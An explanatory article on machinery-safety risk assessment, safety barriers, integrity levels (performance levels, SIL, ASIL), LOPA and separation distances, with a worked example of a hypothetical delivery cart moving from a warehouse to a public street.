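# Fixed risk assessment and safety barriers for autonomous systems in uncontrolled environments

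## What a fixed risk assessment and a safety barrier are

Before a factory puts a new machine to work, safety engineers list the ways it could hurt someone, estimate the risk of each, and fit safety barriers against the hazards that matter. A safety barrier can be anything from a steel fence to a speed limit. The risk assessment is called fixed because the list, the estimates and the barrier settings stay the same while the machine runs. The method is mature in places where the owner can keep strangers away from the machine, but robots, road vehicles, drones and ships that steer themselves also work in places where their owners can't do this.

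Suppose a company builds a driverless delivery cart. At first the cart runs in a closed hall, and its designers can list everyone who may come near it: the pickers on both shifts, a maintenance technician, the cleaner, and an occasional escorted visitor. Then the company wants the cart to carry loads down a public street to a customer. The designers can no longer make that list, because the cart might meet a child on a scooter, a blind man with a cane, or a cyclist riding the wrong way along the pavement, and nobody has told any of them what the cart will do.

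The cart is invented and its figures are illustrative. Its top speed is 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Its reaction time, from a person entering the sensor's range to the brakes acting, is 0.4 s, and it then slows at 1.5 m/s². At top speed it covers 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 m before the brakes act and 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m while braking, so it needs 1.35 m to stop. The company has a good deal of control over who steps into that 1.35 m in the hall, but very little on the street.

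### Hazards, risks and degrees of control

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines the basic terms in a draft revision of ISO 12100, its general standard on the safety of machinery. Harm is physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. The cart's motion and its battery are both hazards. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so a moving cart that nobody can get near is still a hazard but carries very little risk.

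ISO's members voted the draft down in late 2025, and voting on a third version closed on 15 September 2026, according to Certifico's *ISO 12100:2010 in revisione* (2026), so the 2010 edition remains in force. The method has hardly changed. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article from a maker of risk-assessment software, describes the third draft as essentially an editorial revision, and the main diagram of the risk-reduction process is unchanged from 2010.

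A safety function is a function of the control system that carries out a protective measure. The cart's main safety function is braking when a person comes near. ISO instead defines a safety function as any function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Safety functions are meant to reach or keep a safe state, in which the system poses no unacceptable risk. For the cart in the hall, as for most factory machines, that state is standstill. On the street, standstill is less obviously safe, since a cart that stops on a crossing may force people to walk around it into the traffic.

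Müller, Jung and colleagues, in *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, define an autonomous system as a delimited technical system that achieves its objectives systematically, without outside intervention and despite uncertain surroundings. In the hall, the cart barely meets this definition because its owner has removed most of the uncertainty. *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses "open context" to mean surroundings that are uncertain, or that the designers did not fully know when they designed the system. A closely related term is "uncontrolled environment", which means surroundings where the operator cannot decide who and what is present or how they behave. An uncontrolled environment is usually also an open context, because a designer can hardly list in advance what the operator cannot decide, though in principle designers could fully know surroundings that the operator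 does not control.

Operators control their environments to different degrees. A robot in a fenced cell stops when someone opens the door, so its owner controls almost everything around it. In a warehouse, people and machines share the aisles, but the employer chooses and trains the people. A mining company may restrict access just as closely, but it has much less control over dust, water and rock. A hospital sets the rules in its corridors but cannot rule out a confused patient wandering off a ward. On a street, the operator controls little besides the vehicle, though traffic law sets some of the rules that a site manager would set indoors. A ship on the open sea meets few people, but its operator cannot choose the weather or the other vessels. This ordering is rough, because an operator may have close control over who is present and almost none over the physical conditions.

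Safety bodies already distinguish between environments along this scale. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, expects technical and organisational measures to achieve more in restricted company areas than in public road traffic. It still wants companies to subdivide their premises, because traffic conditions differ from one area to the next. ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023), the standard for driverless industrial trucks, has a mandatory annex on preparing the zones in which the trucks run. The cart's designers would probably turn to this standard first, but its scope excludes the additional hazards of trucks in public zones and on public roads, so it would not fully cover the cart outside the gate.

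### The assessment loop

ISO asks designers to take five steps in a fixed order: set the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, evaluate whether it needs reducing, and reduce it if so. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, makes much the same process a legal requirement.

Setting the limits means stating what the machine is for, where and for how long it will run, and who will be around it. Developers of autonomous vehicles state such limits as an operational design domain. ISO tells designers to think about bystanders according to what they are likely to know. Operators of neighbouring machines are well aware of the hazards. Office staff may be less aware of them but know the site rules. Visitors and members of the public, including children, may know neither. The assessment excludes misuse that is illegal or that is not readily predictable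 human behaviour. This exclusion causes few problems in a hall but is harder to apply on a street, where two sensible designers could disagree about whether it covers a teenager who jumps on the back of the cart for a ride.

The designers next identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard, from transport and installation through daily use to scrapping. They go through the tasks people perform on or near the machine and the states it can be in, including the ways it can malfunction. ISO's list of reasons for malfunction includes damaged floors, software errors and, new in the draft, unintended self-evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence. A hazard the designers miss at this step gets no risk estimate and no barrier of its own.

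To estimate a risk, they judge how severe the harm would be and how probable it is. ISO breaks the probability into three elements:

- how much people are exposed to the hazard;
- how likely a hazardous event is, such as a brake failure;
- how well people can avoid or limit the harm once the event has begun.

In the hall, the designers can watch the pickers for a week and count how often they cross the cart's aisle. They also know that the pickers are adults who wear safety shoes and are used to the sound of the cart. On the street, exposure changes by the hour, and both the severity of an injury and the chance of stepping aside depend on whether the person is a commuter or a toddler. A single estimate has to cover everyone, and if it is cautious enough for a toddler, the cart may have to move very slowly everywhere.

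Many of these estimates are qualitative because data or resources are limited. ISO accepts this and advises putting effort into reducing risk rather than pursuing absolute precision. It also warns against treating an accident-free record as a sign of low risk. This matters for autonomous machines because many are too new to have a record.

Risk evaluation is the step of deciding whether to reduce a risk further. The draft's criterion is "tolerable risk", the level that society accepts in a given context, with legal requirements as the minimum. Much of the dispute over the revision is about this term. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation wants the standard to match EU law, which refers to "residual risk" and does not recognise "tolerable risk". According to IBF Solutions, the French labour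 ministry has a more practical worry, that a manufacturer could declare a risk tolerable and so skip the reduction process that the law requires. This objection has some force, because the party that decides when to stop reducing risk is usually the one that would pay for the next barrier.

Reduction follows an order of priority, which ISO calls the three-step method.

1. Remove the hazard, or shrink it through the design itself. Halving the cart's top speed to 0.75 m/s cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter and its stopping distance from 1.35 m to about 0.49 m.
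2. Where design cannot do enough, add protection: guards, devices that detect people, and complementary measures such as an emergency stop.
3. Tell users about the risks that remain, through instructions, warnings and training requirements.

The order is based on experience. A cart designed to be slow and light stays that way, but even a well-designed safeguard can fail or be bypassed, and people do not always follow instructions. Designers may not use the third step as a substitute for the other two. It can do little on a street anyway, because pedestrians have never seen the cart's handbook and get almost no information beyond a beeper and a flashing light.

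After each measure, the designers check whether it has created a new hazard. If stronger brakes would throw the load off the cart, they add that hazard to the list and repeat the process. They stop when they judge the risk adequately reduced, and the assessment is fixed from then on. ISO requires them to update the underlying information as the design develops or when the machine needs modification, but a new school on the cart's route meets neither condition.

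Müller and colleagues, who discuss 40 publications on the safety of autonomous systems, find the same dependence in a design process for an autonomous ferry. The process relies on a fixed number of potential accidents and hazards, cannot adapt to unknown scenarios, and estimates risk from current statistics, which may change. They criticise the structure of the method but do not show that ferries designed this way have more accidents. Their criticism would apply almost unchanged to the cart's assessment.

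### Where the idea of a barrier comes from

*Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) traces the concept to the energy model of accidents, which Gibson pioneered in 1961 and Haddon later developed into ten strategies for prevention. The model consists of a source of energy, a vulnerable target, and a barrier that separates them. For the cart, a designer can reduce the energy at the source (less speed, less mass), put something in between (a fence), protect the target (safety shoes), or separate the two in time by running the cart only when the hall is empty.

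The nuclear industry later placed barriers one behind another, assuming that people and equipment will sometimes fail, and called the practice defence in depth. In 1997, Reason described it as successive layers of protection. By then the term "barrier" covered procedures and supervision as well as walls, and Sklet found no definition shared across industries. He proposed that a safety barrier is any measure, whether a physical object or not, that people plan in order to stop an accident or other unwanted event from happening, to control it, or to mitigate its effects. On an oil platform, an inspection that reveals corrosion helps prevent a leak, shutting down the process limits how much escapes, and escape routes reduce the loss of life if the leak catches fire. A later review, *Safety Barriers* (2020), leaves out control and includes only preventing hazardous events and mitigating their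 consequences.

This definition is so broad that almost anything might count as a barrier. Sklet narrows it by requiring a barrier to have a direct and significant effect on the course of an accident. Gas detectors are part of a barrier, while testing them influences how well the barrier performs. Likewise, the cart's scanner, controller and brakes together form one barrier, though none would be enough alone, and the technician's training influences how well that barrier performs.

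Barriers can also be passive or active. A fence is passive because it protects people without having to respond to them. The cart's protective stop is active because a sensor must detect the person, a controller must decide to stop, and the brakes must act. The barrier fails if any of these steps fails or takes too long. Sklet therefore describes a barrier's performance by its response time, reliability and robustness as well as its effect, and for safety functions the standards express the required reliability as graded integrity levels. When the cart leaves the hall, most of the protection has to come from active barriers, because its owner cannot fence a public street.

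### A bow-tie diagram for the cart

A bow-tie diagram shows the barriers for one hazard. The event at which people lose control of the hazard is in the middle. Causes lead into it from the left, and consequences fan out to the right. The left half is a simplified fault tree, which works back from an event to its causes, and the right half is a simplified event tree, which works forward to the outcomes. The earliest mention usually cited is in 1979 course notes from the chemical company ICI, and Shell had made the diagrams part of its business practice by the early 1990s.

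For the cart, take its motion as the hazard. The central event is that the cart is travelling at top speed with a person in its path less than 1.35 m away, so that braking can no longer prevent contact. In the hall, the left side might have these causes and preventive barriers:

- A picker steps out from between two racks. A rail at the end of the racks makes pickers come out where the scanner can detect them, and the cart slows down near the opening.
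- An overhanging load blocks the scanner. A frame at the loading station stops any load that is too wide.
- The brakes have worn, so that the cart needs more than 1.35 m. An automatic brake test at the start of each shift keeps a weak cart parked.

The right side has the consequences, with the barriers that mitigate them:

- The cart strikes the person's legs. The brakes are already taking off speed, and a soft front spreads the blow.
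- The person falls and a wheel runs over a foot. A skirt close to the floor keeps feet away from the wheels.
- The cart pins the person against a rack. A pressure-sensitive bumper cuts the drive, and a manual brake release lets a colleague push the cart back.

Braking that starts too late to prevent a collision can still remove much of the cart's energy. If the person appears 1 m ahead, the cart travels 0.6 m before the brakes act and brakes over the remaining 0.4 m. It hits the person at about 1.0 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, with less than half of its original energy.

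The protective stop thus works on both sides of the diagram, since it prevents the central event when the scanner detects someone in time and makes the impact less severe when it does not. Sklet notes the same ambiguity in process plants, where a shutdown against overpressure prevents a release but only controls an overpressure that has already begun. Whether a barrier is classed as preventing or controlling depends on which event the analyst puts in the middle. The diagram can therefore show two barriers where the cart has only one. If the scanner fails, the cart loses both the early stop and the late braking, which is why some definitions of a protection layer require independence between layers. The bumper helps in that case only if it has its own switch and its own path to the drive.

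On the street, the right half of the bow-tie still applies fairly well, though it needs at least one addition, that the cart could knock someone into the path of a car. The left half applies less well, because the pavement has no rail to channel people into view and the designers cannot tell when their list of causes is complete. Causes could include a van parked across the kerb, a dog on a long lead or a crowd leaving a football ground. *ReSonAte* (2021) judges design-time hazard analysis inadequate for highly dynamic situations and proposes a way of estimating risk during operation, though its method also starts from bow-ties that engineers draw at design time. A cause missing from the bow-tie has no preventive barrier of its own, but the soft front and the bumper still work against it because they do not depend on why the person was there.

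## Turning estimated risk into required barrier reliability

The cart's protective stop can fail, so its designers use the risk assessment to decide how rarely it must do so. The greater the risk without the stop, the more reliable the stop must be. Engineers express this requirement as an integrity level, using different scales for factory machines, process plants and cars.

### The machinery risk graph

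Designers of machine controls follow ISO 13849-1, which contains a risk graph, a decision tree of three questions with two possible answers each. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from DGUV's research institute, explains how designers choose the answers.

- Severity: S1 is a slight injury that normally heals, and S2 is a permanent injury or death.
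- Exposure: F2 applies if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes. Otherwise F1 applies, provided they are there for no more than a twentieth of the operating time.
- Avoidance: P1 means that a person could get out of the way under specific conditions, and P2 that this is scarcely possible.

The answers lead to a required performance level, from a (least demanding) to e.

| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance possible (P1) | Avoidance scarcely possible (P2) |
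|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | a | b |
| S1 | F2 | b | c |
| S2 | F1 | c | d |
| S2 | F2 | d | e |

Designers go through the graph once for each safety function, assuming that function does not exist. They may count other measures that work independently of it, such as a fence. When judging avoidance, they consider only what a person could physically do, because a control component that helps in normal operation might be the part that fails.

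Hauke and colleagues apply the graph to a paper-cutting guillotine. The operator lines up the stack by hand under a clamping bar and a knife, which can break bones or amputate fingers (S2). The operator's hands are in the danger zone all the time (F2), and the bar and knife drop too fast to dodge (P2). Safety functions such as the light curtain that interrupts the cut must therefore reach level e. The knife could also cut someone while at rest, but the clamping bar covers it mechanically in that position, so this hazard needs no safety function.

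The 2023 edition of the standard gives more guidance on avoidance, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). P2 applies if the danger arises too quickly, the person cannot perceive it, or the person has no room to escape. Unskilled users and complicated operation count only in combination with other unfavourable factors. Designers now assume by default that the hazardous event will happen, but they may lower the required performance level by one if they can justify a low probability in writing. This default seems sensible, since manufacturers rarely have good data on how often a new machine will cause hazardous events.

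In the hall, a cart wheel that crushes a foot could cause permanent injury (S2), and the pickers cross the cart's aisle many times an hour (F2). They can see it coming and step aside (P1), so the protective stop needs level d. On the street, a blind pedestrian may not perceive the cart, so P2 applies and the stop needs level e. Designers use the graph only when no product standard for that type of machine already sets the level.

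### The failure rates behind the levels

Each performance level stands for a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone. A fault that makes the cart stop unnecessarily is a nuisance and does not count.

Safety integrity levels (SILs) come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. They run from 1 to 4 and use two measures. Engineers use dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously or more than once a year. They use the probability of failure on demand for functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant.

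| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | SIL | Probability of failure on demand for that SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Redmill's *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* explains that the two SIL scales differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours.

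These rates are easier to judge for a fleet than for a single machine. At the highest failure rate level d allows, one cart running day and night would have a dangerous failure about every 114 years. A thousand carts, each running 4,000 hours a year, would have four dangerous failures a year at that rate, and 0.4 at the highest rate level e allows. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the cart's way before someone notices the fault.

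Engineers can assign a SIL in several ways. IEC 61508 illustrates a risk graph, and *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) lists the usual parameters of such a graph: the consequence, the exposure, the possibility of failing to avoid the hazard, and the probability of the unwanted event. Machine builders can instead use the points system in IEC 62061, which grew out of work that the British safety regulator, HSE, funded and published as *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)*. They add the scores for exposure, probability and avoidance to get a class, then combine the class with the severity. In an example on *Standards Functional Safety and Risk Assessment*, a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, scores of 4, 3 and 5 give a class of 12.

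### Controllability without a driver

Under ISO 26262, carmakers rate each hazardous event for severity (up to S3), exposure to the driving situation (up to E4) and controllability (up to C3, which means difficult or impossible to control). An event in the top class on all three scales gets ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level. Each class lower on any scale generally lowers the result by one level, through C, B and A to QM, where ordinary quality management is enough. An ASIL is not a band of failures per hour, and ISO 26262 gives no conversion to SILs, though commercial publications often align ASIL D with SIL 3.

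*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes controllability as the ability of an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training, to avoid the harm. If the brakes pull slightly to one side, such a driver can correct by steering. The carmaker may count this ability in its risk assessment, but not for a vehicle without a driver.

One response is to rate every hazardous event C3, as *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) does for a fully automated vehicle. This is cautious, but Shah and Ibarra (2025) point out in *Controllability and Driving Automation* that it tightens the requirements even for components that are unrelated to the automation and fail in the same ways as before. In their view, analysts must either accept this worst case or depart from the standard. They would like a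 new definition of controllability, but warn that a careless one could introduce new risks.

Another response is to ask whether people outside the vehicle can avoid the harm. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) does this for an unmanned vehicle that follows a roadworks crew along a motorway's hard shoulder at up to 12 km/h. At first, keeping the vehicle on the hard shoulder required a high ASIL for the sensors, control logic and actuators. Adding a limit on the steering angle makes a faulty vehicle drift into the next lane more slowly, which gives other drivers more time to react and lowers the rating for lane keeping from ASIL D to B. The steering limit itself must then meet ASIL D. This seems worthwhile, because a steering limit is much easier to test than a perception system.

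The same analysis rated the detection of obstacles in the vehicle's path only QM, on the ground that the people involved can generally cope with such a slow vehicle. For the cart, the rating depends heavily on whom the designers have in mind. Because the cart is even slower, they could argue that detecting pedestrians needs no ASIL either, but a toddler can't be expected to cope with it. Stolte and colleagues based severity and controllability purely on expert judgement, and they accept that this can lead to missed scenarios.

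*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) proposes two measures to supplement controllability. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback system in time, and predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Transferability is graded from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no usable fallback), and the class claimed in the design is compared with the class that tests support in a given situation. A truck designed to pull onto the hard shoulder might be rated T1 in the design but T3 in tests where the shoulder is blocked. A gap of two classes invalidates the claim for that situation unless the designers change the truck or restrict where it drives. The proposal lets engineers test for what a driver would have contributed, but its thresholds still need calibrating for each type of vehicle and situation.

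### Several barriers against one event

An integrity level applies to one safety function, but a serious hazard usually has several barriers in front of it. Process engineers combine them with layers of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often an initiating event occurs and multiply by the probability that each barrier fails when needed. For a single initiating event, Jahanian gives the formula as

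w_HE = w_IE × p₁ × p₂ × …

where w_HE is the frequency of the hazardous event, w_IE is the frequency of the initiating event, and each p is a barrier's probability of failure on demand.

Suppose a navigation fault steers the cart towards a bus queue once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. A camera should stop the cart but fails on one demand in ten. If the camera fails, a laser scanner should stop the cart, but it fails on one demand in a hundred. The cart then runs into the queue 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

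Engineers also work backwards from the tolerable risk to the reliability a barrier needs. Suppose the company tolerates 0.0001 collisions a year. With only the camera, the estimate is 0.01 a year, which is a hundred times too high, so the scanner must fail on no more than one demand in a hundred. This is the strict end of SIL 1.

Now let fog blind both sensors together on 2% of demands, while on the other 98% they fail independently as before:

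0.1 × (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.1 × 0.02098 ≈ 0.0021 a year

That is about once in 480 years, or about twenty times more often than the first estimate. Nearly all of the risk comes from the fog. A scanner ten times more reliable in clear air would only lower the result from 0.0021 to 0.0020. Adding a sensor that works in fog and fails independently on one demand in ten would lower it to about 0.0002.

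Testing each sensor separately would underestimate the risk, because the sensors fail on the same days. With the foggy days included, the camera fails on 11.8% of demands and the scanner on about 3%. If the engineers multiply those figures, they get 0.00035 collisions a year, which is still only a sixth of the correct figure.

LOPA engineers know about this limit, and Jahanian stresses that barriers must be independent of each other and of the initiating event. The second condition is easy to overlook. If fog also causes navigation faults, it will be present on far more than 2% of demands. Where engineers cannot ignore such links, Jahanian recommends a fault tree, in which fog can appear once as a shared cause of both sensor failures. Fault trees need special software and expertise, and someone still has to think of the fog and estimate how often it matters.

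Jahanian's own method handles barriers that share subsystems, as fire suppression, smoke extraction and evacuation may in a road tunnel. It goes through every combination of working and failed subsystems, and the ten subsystems in his case study give 1,024 combinations. The method still assumes that subsystems fail independently, so fog that affected several of them would need separate treatment too.

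### Criticism of risk graphs and integrity levels

Much of the criticism of risk graphs is about calibration. Pearce, Catmur and Stevens, drawing on hazard studies in process plants, warn of pitfalls when engineers copy the example graph from IEC 61508 without adjusting it to their own acceptable risk criteria. Omron's *What Factors Should I Take Into Account*, a help page from an automation equipment maker, gives the usual reply that the standard's figures are only examples and users must check that following the graph leaves a tolerable risk. This is correct, but it supports the criticism, and calibration is hardest for a new kind of machine with no accident record. *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL Determination* (2014) describes risk graphs as useful for a first screening before LOPA, but adds that they are still widely used as a stand-alone method.

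Braband and Schäbe (2015), in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition*, object on mathematical grounds that multiplying uncertain estimates makes the result more uncertain than any of them. As a rule of thumb, they estimate that the spread grows by about 50% for one operation and by another 30% for each further one. A SIL band covers a factor of ten. If the classes for exposure or avoidance are also a factor of ten wide, the true requirement may easily fall in the neighbouring level. They conclude that the risk graph in IEC 61508 and the risk matrix in ISO 26262 are "not well constructed".

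Braband and Schäbe's remedy is to make the input classes narrower than the output bands, with steps of √10, or about 3.2. Some semi-quantitative risk analyses already do this. The machinery graph is coarser. It gives the same exposure rating to a danger zone that someone enters briefly every 20 minutes and one that someone enters once a year. Braband and Schäbe do not show that machines rated this way hurt more people, and designers who choose the higher-risk answer when in doubt will often end up with more reliability than they need.

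Redmill rejects the claim that a system has a certain SIL because its developers followed the process for that SIL. Engineers can estimate how fast hardware wears out from past use, but software faults are design errors present from the start, and no practical amount of testing can confirm failure rates as low as the standards require. In his view, following the process makes a system more trustworthy but does not prove its failure rate. He still regards SILs as a convenient shorthand for a target and a guide to how rigorous development should be.

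Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, tests the link between process and failure rate with figures from a real project. The software had 200,000 lines of new code, and its developers followed a SIL 1 process. They found 800 faults before release, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. He then used a formula for the worst-case failure rate λ of software with N remaining faults after T hours of testing, if developers fix each fault when it first causes a failure:

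λ ≤ N / (e × T), where e ≈ 2.718

With 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gives a worst-case estimate of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without one, so the estimate was probably pessimistic, but 3,000 hours is far too short to demonstrate SIL 1. The system was still acceptable in use because measures outside the software limited the harm.

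These data come from one anonymised project two decades ago, though Bishop considers them fairly typical of SIL 1 developments. He proposes fixing the scheme by defining a separate software level based on how many dangerous faults are likely to remain. A small program would then qualify more easily than a large one written with the same care. On the cart, a short program that cuts the drive when the scanner detects something is therefore much more likely to meet a strict target than the program that plans the route.

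### Six premises of the fixed method

Even with better calibration and narrower classes, the fixed method would depend on six premises. LOPA explicitly requires barriers to be independent, but most of the other premises are implicit in the steps of the assessment. A fenced robot cell satisfies all six fairly well.

1. Designers can list the hazards in advance. The cell contains one robot with known tools and workpieces, and people go in only for a few tasks, such as clearing a jam or changing a gripper.
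2. They know the exposure and the operating conditions. The owner can log every opening of the door and also decides on the lighting, the floor and the temperature.
3. Barriers detect what they must and fail independently. A door switch only has to distinguish an open door from a closed one, whoever opens it. Shared causes do exist: Hauke and colleagues mention a surge in the power supply that could knock out two controllers at once. In a cell such causes are few enough for designers to find most of them and add protection.
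4. The machine's behaviour is bounded. The arm repeats a program that engineers have checked, and even a faulty arm cannot exceed its physical reach or top speed, so they know where to put the fence and how strong to make it. The control software is usually conventional too, which matters because the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence, as DGUV notes.
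5. One worst-case value can stand for every situation at tolerable cost. Hauke and colleagues describe a large machine with 20 emergency-stop buttons and 50 drives. Nobody can predict which button someone will press or where the person in danger will be, so the designers calculate for the least favourable place. In a robot cell they can likewise assume that anyone who opens the door is about to meet the arm at full speed. This assumption is wrong most of the time, but it costs the owner only some lost production.
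6. The machine can always reach a safe state. In most cells it is enough to cut the power to the drives, with a brake on any axis that could drop under its own weight. The arm can then stay where it is for as long as necessary.

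## Guards, detection zones and speed limits in controlled workplaces

A fenced robot cell satisfies the six premises mainly because nobody can get near the robot while it moves. Few factories can keep people away from every moving robot, since workers have to load parts, collect finished ones and walk past with trolleys. Engineers have therefore developed barriers that let people come closer, but these require designers to know more in advance, such as how fast someone walks, how long the machine takes to stop or how hard it may press on a hand.

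### From the fence to the laser scanner

A fixed guard is a fence or cover that people can remove only with a tool. It is a passive barrier, so it only has to be strong enough to hold back the machine and anything the machine might throw, too tall to reach over, and free of gaps large enough to reach through.

Where people need regular access, designers fit a gate with an interlock, a switch that cuts power to the drives when someone opens the gate. If a person could reach the robot before the arm stops, the gate also needs a lock that holds it shut until then. Closing the gate should not restart the robot, because someone may still be inside. A person outside has to check that the cell is empty and press a reset button.

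A light curtain is a row of light beams between two posts. The machine stops when a hand or body interrupts a beam, which suits a press that an operator loads several times a minute. But the curtain can't hold anyone back, so it protects people only if the machine stops before they reach its moving parts.

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a plane, often horizontally at shin height, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers program an outer warning zone, in which a person's presence slows the machine, and an inner protective zone, in which it stops the machine. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, describe robot cells where the speed changes gradually between the two boundaries:

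speed = full speed × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, d₀ is the edge of the protective zone and d₁ is the edge of the warning zone. If the edges are at 1.5 m and 3.5 m, the robot would slow to half speed when a person is 2.5 m away. More elaborate rules exist, but a safety assessor can easily follow this one during acceptance tests.

### How far away a light curtain must stand

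ISO 13855 contains the rule for placing light curtains and similar devices. In its 2010 edition, the minimum distance is

S = K × T + C

- S is the distance between the curtain and the hazard.
- K is the speed at which a person or hand approaches.
- T is the total time from the interruption of a beam to the end of the hazardous movement.
- C is an allowance for how far a body part can get through the curtain before the device detects it.

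C depends on the curtain's resolution d, the size of the smallest object that it reliably detects. For curtains with a resolution of 40 mm or finer, Datalogic's *Photoelectric Devices for Safety*, a manufacturer's guide, gives K as 2,000 mm/s and C as 8 × (d − 14 mm), with a minimum of zero. If S exceeds 500 mm, engineers may recalculate it with a K of 1,600 mm/s. Coarser curtains, with a resolution of up to 70 mm, cannot reliably detect a hand. For these, Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* gives a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s and a C of 850 mm, about the length of an arm.

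If a press stops 0.15 s after someone interrupts a beam, a light curtain with a resolution of 14 mm must stand 300 mm away, and one with a resolution of 30 mm must stand 428 mm away. At 50 mm the distance rises to 1,090 mm, and the operator has to step forward and back for every part.

The 2025 edition separates the allowance into a reaching distance D and a supplement Z:

S = K × T + D + Z

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) explains that Z covers measurement errors and the object size a sensor needs for reliable detection. For vehicles, Z also includes supplements for insufficient ground clearance and for brakes that lose torque. DGUV gives the example of a camera system above a robot that stops within 0.3 s. If the system can detect an object 55 mm across, which is enough to detect an upper arm, the distance is 973 mm. If the smallest object it can reliably detect is 70 mm across, it may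 miss the arm, and the distance rises to 1,450 mm.

Both editions depend on the assumption that people walk at no more than 1.6 m/s. DGUV's research institute tested this with 20 people who assembled parts next to a virtual robot, and the results supported the figure. However, the participants were working at a turntable, and the 2010 edition (ISO, 2010) does not consider running, jumping or falling. According to DGUV, the standard applies only to people aged 14 or over. A factory owner can usually enforce that age limit and forbid running, but this is not possible on a street.

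### Keeping a moving machine away from people

The press stays where it is, but a robot arm or a cart may move towards someone who is walking towards it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people, deals with this through speed and separation monitoring. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes its protective separation distance as the shortest distance the specification permits between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot:

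S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is how far the robot moves during its reaction time.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before detection.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

The distance can be short for a light robot arm. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 m, before allowances for the sensor, for an arm whose tool moves at up to 5 m/s, with a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm. The 50 mm stopping distance seems optimistic, because an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 100 ms travels 250 mm. Using 250 mm would raise the result to about 0.44 m.

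If a person walks straight towards the delivery cart at 1.6 m/s, its reaction time of 0.4 s and braking of 1.5 m/s² lead to the following distances, before allowances for sensor error and reach:

| Cart speed | Cart's travel before braking | Cart's braking distance | Person's approach | Total | Time for a 60 m run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 2.24 m | 3.59 m | 40 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.33 m | 1.71 m | 2.44 m | 60 s |
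| 0.5 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.08 m | 1.17 m | 1.46 m | 120 s |

At top speed the cart thus needs about 3.6 m of clear floor, compared with 1.35 m if the person stands still, because the person covers most of the distance. Slowing to 0.5 m/s reduces the clear floor needed by 2.1 m but triples the journey time. Allowances can add to the total. DGUV gives a reaching distance of up to 1.2 m for someone who leans over a horizontal detection zone with an outstretched arm, which would raise the total at top speed to about 4.8 m.

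The designers could also fit brakes twice as strong, which would reduce the 3.6 m to about 2.4 m if the load stayed in place. Halving the reaction time would save only about 0.6 m. Where a rack limits the scanner's view to 2 m, the unmodified cart may travel at no more than about 0.79 m/s.

A large zone also makes the cart stop more often, because more people walk into it. Suppose each intrusion makes the cart wait 3 s and lose another second through braking and accelerating. Over 60 m, a cart running at top speed would have to stop 20 times to be as slow as one that travelled at 0.5 m/s without stopping. The large zone is clearly better in a quiet aisle, but beside a busy packing station a lower speed and a smaller zone may deliver the load sooner.

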